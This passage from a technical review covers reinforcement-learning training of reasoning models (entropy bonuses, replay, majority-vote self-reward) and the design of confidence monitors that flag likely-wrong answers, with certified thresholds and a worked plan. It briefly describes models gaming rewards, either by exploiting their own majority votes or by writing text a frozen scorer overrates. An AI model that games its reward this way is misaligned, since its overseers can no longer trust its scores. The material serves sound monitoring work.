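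Entropy bonuses have a poor record. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* found that a simple bonus often made entropy explode until the model wrote incoherent text. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a bonus kept token entropy above GRPO's, but the benefit to reasoning faded as training continued. *PAEC* (2026) had more success with a penalty that applies only when entropy at selected positions falls too low. Entropy then settled at a moderate level, and the share of problems solved in 16 attempts was competitive with Clip-Cov's. Giving uncertain tokens larger advantages is riskier. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up a collapse already under way, because it magnifies whatever change is happening at those tokens.

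Replay trains the model again on whole solutions it found earlier. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one verified example of each distinct solution and keep training on all of them equally, however rarely the model now produces them. This increased both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions across three model sizes and five kinds of problem. The method requires a checker that can tell solutions apart, and it could make semantic entropy less useful as a monitor on questions with several right answers.

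#### Whether preserved entropy improves calibration

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also has the most direct test. It compares the average token log-probability of right and wrong responses after training the same model with entropy bonuses of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them. The negative bonus made this worse, and the positive bonuses reduced it, the larger one more than the smaller.

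This result is partly arithmetic. The average log-probability of a model's own samples is roughly its negative token entropy, so a bonus that raises entropy has to lower this kind of confidence, whether or not the confidence becomes more accurate. The gap between right and wrong responses is also hard to interpret. If the average log-probability goes from −0.10 to −0.05 for right responses and from −0.20 to −0.10 for wrong ones, the gap halves, but the ranking can stay the same. The paper's comparison doesn't use ECE or AUROC, which would settle the matter.

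The effect may also be limited, since Ma and colleagues' model became nearly certain of its answers even with a higher upper clipping limit. There is therefore good evidence that preserving entropy helps exploration, but only suggestive evidence that it protects a monitor. A team should still measure the spread of final answers, which can shrink while token entropy rises.

### Earlier checkpoints as scorers

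Keeping the base and SFT checkpoints requires only storage, and both are useful for comparison. The base model can serve as the reference for DACA's temperature fit, and training can restart from the SFT model if a later stage fails. Neither should supply the reward for further training, since a model can learn to write text that a frozen scorer scores too highly.

Using an old checkpoint in the monitor is more tempting. If the SFT model and the trained model give different answers, the monitor could flag the question. The obvious objection is that the older model may not know what the newer one has learned. Suppose that both answer 1,000 questions and RLVR has raised accuracy from 60% to 70%:

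| | Questions | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 570 | Accepts |
| Only the new model right | 130 | False alarm |
| Only the old model right | 30 | Catches the error |
| Both wrong, different answers | 120 | Catches the error |
| Both wrong, same answer | 150 | Misses the error |

The monitor flags 280 answers and finds 150 of the 300 errors. Reviewing 280 answers at random would find 84, so disagreement between the two models is informative. But the monitor misses the other 150 errors because both models make them. Its 130 false alarms are all on questions that RLVR taught the model to answer, so more effective training will produce more false alarms.

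These numbers are invented, and using an SFT checkpoint this way is untested. A team can fill in the same table from its own labeled questions in an afternoon. If disagreement with the checkpoint helps, it works better as one input to a fitted score than as a rule by itself, because fitting can give little weight to an outdated checkpoint's answers.

### A labeled holdout and a safe threshold

For all the later decisions, the team needs questions with known answers that it hasn't used in any training stage, including SFT, or to make the CalibSFT targets. It should divide them into three sets, one for choosing checkpoints, one for fitting confidence scores and one for setting the threshold. If it used the same questions for all three, each choice would partly fit the quirks of those questions, and the final error estimate would be too low.

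The *Pitfalls* paper shows how to set the threshold with a guarantee. The team picks the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted answers and tries 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. At each one, it counts the accepted answers, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. It then finds the error rate $u$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

$$\Pr\left(X\le k\mid n,u\right)=\frac{0.05}{101}$$

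Here $X$ is the number of errors in $n$ answers with a true error rate of $u$. Dividing 0.05 by 101 corrects for trying 101 thresholds. The team uses the lowest threshold whose $u$ is within the limit. If users' questions resemble the labeled ones, the true error rate among accepted answers is then within the limit with at least 95% probability.

This takes more labels than a team might expect. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes 73 accepted answers, and certifying at most 1% takes 758. With 20 errors in 400 accepted answers, the observed rate is 5%, which is low enough to certify the 10% limit.

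The guarantee doesn't prevent a weak monitor from sending every question to review, so it is more useful with a score that ranks well. On math with a limit of 10%, the model trained with RLVR and then ReDoubt could answer 29% of questions without review. Adding CalibSFT between the two stages raised this to 66%, and a perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On other tasks with a limit of 20%, the share rose from 0% to 18%.

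### When to stop and when to refit

He and colleagues treat a growing gap between the majority-vote reward and the true reward as the sign that a model is exploiting its own votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating wrong votes as fixed when they get worse during training. Checking the model only before self-reward begins is therefore not enough. The 1% mark from the screening test doesn't work as a stopping rule either, because the model is already ruined when it reaches that mark.

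A practical rule is to stop when the self-reward keeps rising while accuracy on the holdout falls. The team can separate a real fall from noise by comparing checkpoints on the same questions. If $b$ questions have gone from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the net loss is $b-c$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. A reasonable trigger for stopping is a net loss of more than two standard errors, relative to the best checkpoint, at two checks in a row. The team then returns to that checkpoint. This threshold is a judgment, and nobody has tuned it for this purpose. The checks have to be frequent because three of the seven models in the screening test collapsed within 22 steps.

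Monitors need a similar routine after every stage that changes the weights, and after any change to the prompt. The team runs the old monitor on the new model and compares AUROC and the share of answers it flags:

- If the AUROC is about the same, the team only sets a new threshold.
- If the AUROC has fallen, it refits the score on the new model's answers.
- If refitting doesn't help, it tries another signal, such as agreement between samples.

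With 600 labeled questions, 180 of them answered incorrectly, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.01 is no reason to act. Fitting an old score to new answers takes little effort, but a certified threshold never carries over to a new model, because its guarantee applies only to the model that produced the labeled answers.

### A worked plan

Suppose a team has an 8B base model, 20,000 technical questions with answers, another 20,000 without answers, and 2,000 labeled questions from real users. It plans to run SFT, RLVR and a self-reward stage, then deploy a monitor that accepts answers with an error rate of at most 10%.

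1. Divide the 2,000 user questions into 600 for choosing checkpoints, 600 for fitting scores and 800 for the threshold. Fix the prompt, temperature and answer length for all later tests. (Standard statistical practice.)

2. Run SFT. Measure accuracy, and measure ECE and AUROC for token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence. If the loss on the checkpoint questions starts to rise, go back to the checkpoint before it did. Keep both the base and SFT models. (Inferred from the link between cross-entropy and calibration.)

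3. If there are several candidate models of similar size, run the screening test on each, using questions with answers. Reject one that collapses at step 20 if another lasts beyond 100. If they collapse at 130 and 170, choose on other grounds. (Tested on seven models.)

4. Sample eight responses to each of 300 questions with answers. If the majority answer is usually wrong or all eight usually agree, skip self-reward. Otherwise, train on the unlabeled questions by majority vote, with one update per batch, and check every 10 steps. Suppose that accuracy is 58% at the start, 61% at step 20 and 57% at step 30, while agreement keeps rising. Between steps 20 and 30, 40 of the 600 questions went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The net loss of 24 is 3.2 standard errors. If step 40 confirms it, return to step 20. (The collapse is tested. The position before RLVR and the exact trigger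 are inferred.)

5. Run RLVR from that checkpoint, again with one update per batch. Track accuracy and the entropy of final answers. If the answers converge while accuracy stands still, stop or try Clip-Cov. Choose the final checkpoint by accuracy. (Tested for exploration, untested for monitoring.)

6. Repeat all the measurements from the second step on the new model. Suppose that stated confidence now has an AUROC of 0.58 and agreement has 0.74. Fit a correction to agreement on the 600 fitting questions, and test whether disagreement with the SFT model improves it. (Refitting is inferred from the failure of old monitors. The use of the SFT model is untested.)

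7. If ten samples per answer cost too much in use, or 0.74 is too low, train stated confidence with CalibSFT and then ReDoubt. Check that accuracy hasn't fallen, then fit the correction again. Don't run any more reward training after this. (Tested on one model, which trained only on math, with eight math benchmarks and eight others.)

8. Set the threshold on the last 800 questions. If it accepts 400 answers with 20 errors, it meets the 10% limit. If no threshold does, send every answer to review until there are more labels or a better score. (The guarantee is a proven result for questions like the labeled ones.)

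9. After deployment, have reviewers check a random sample of accepted answers every week, and raise an alarm if the share of flagged answers shifts suddenly. If the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes, go back to the sixth step with fresh labels. (Inferred.)
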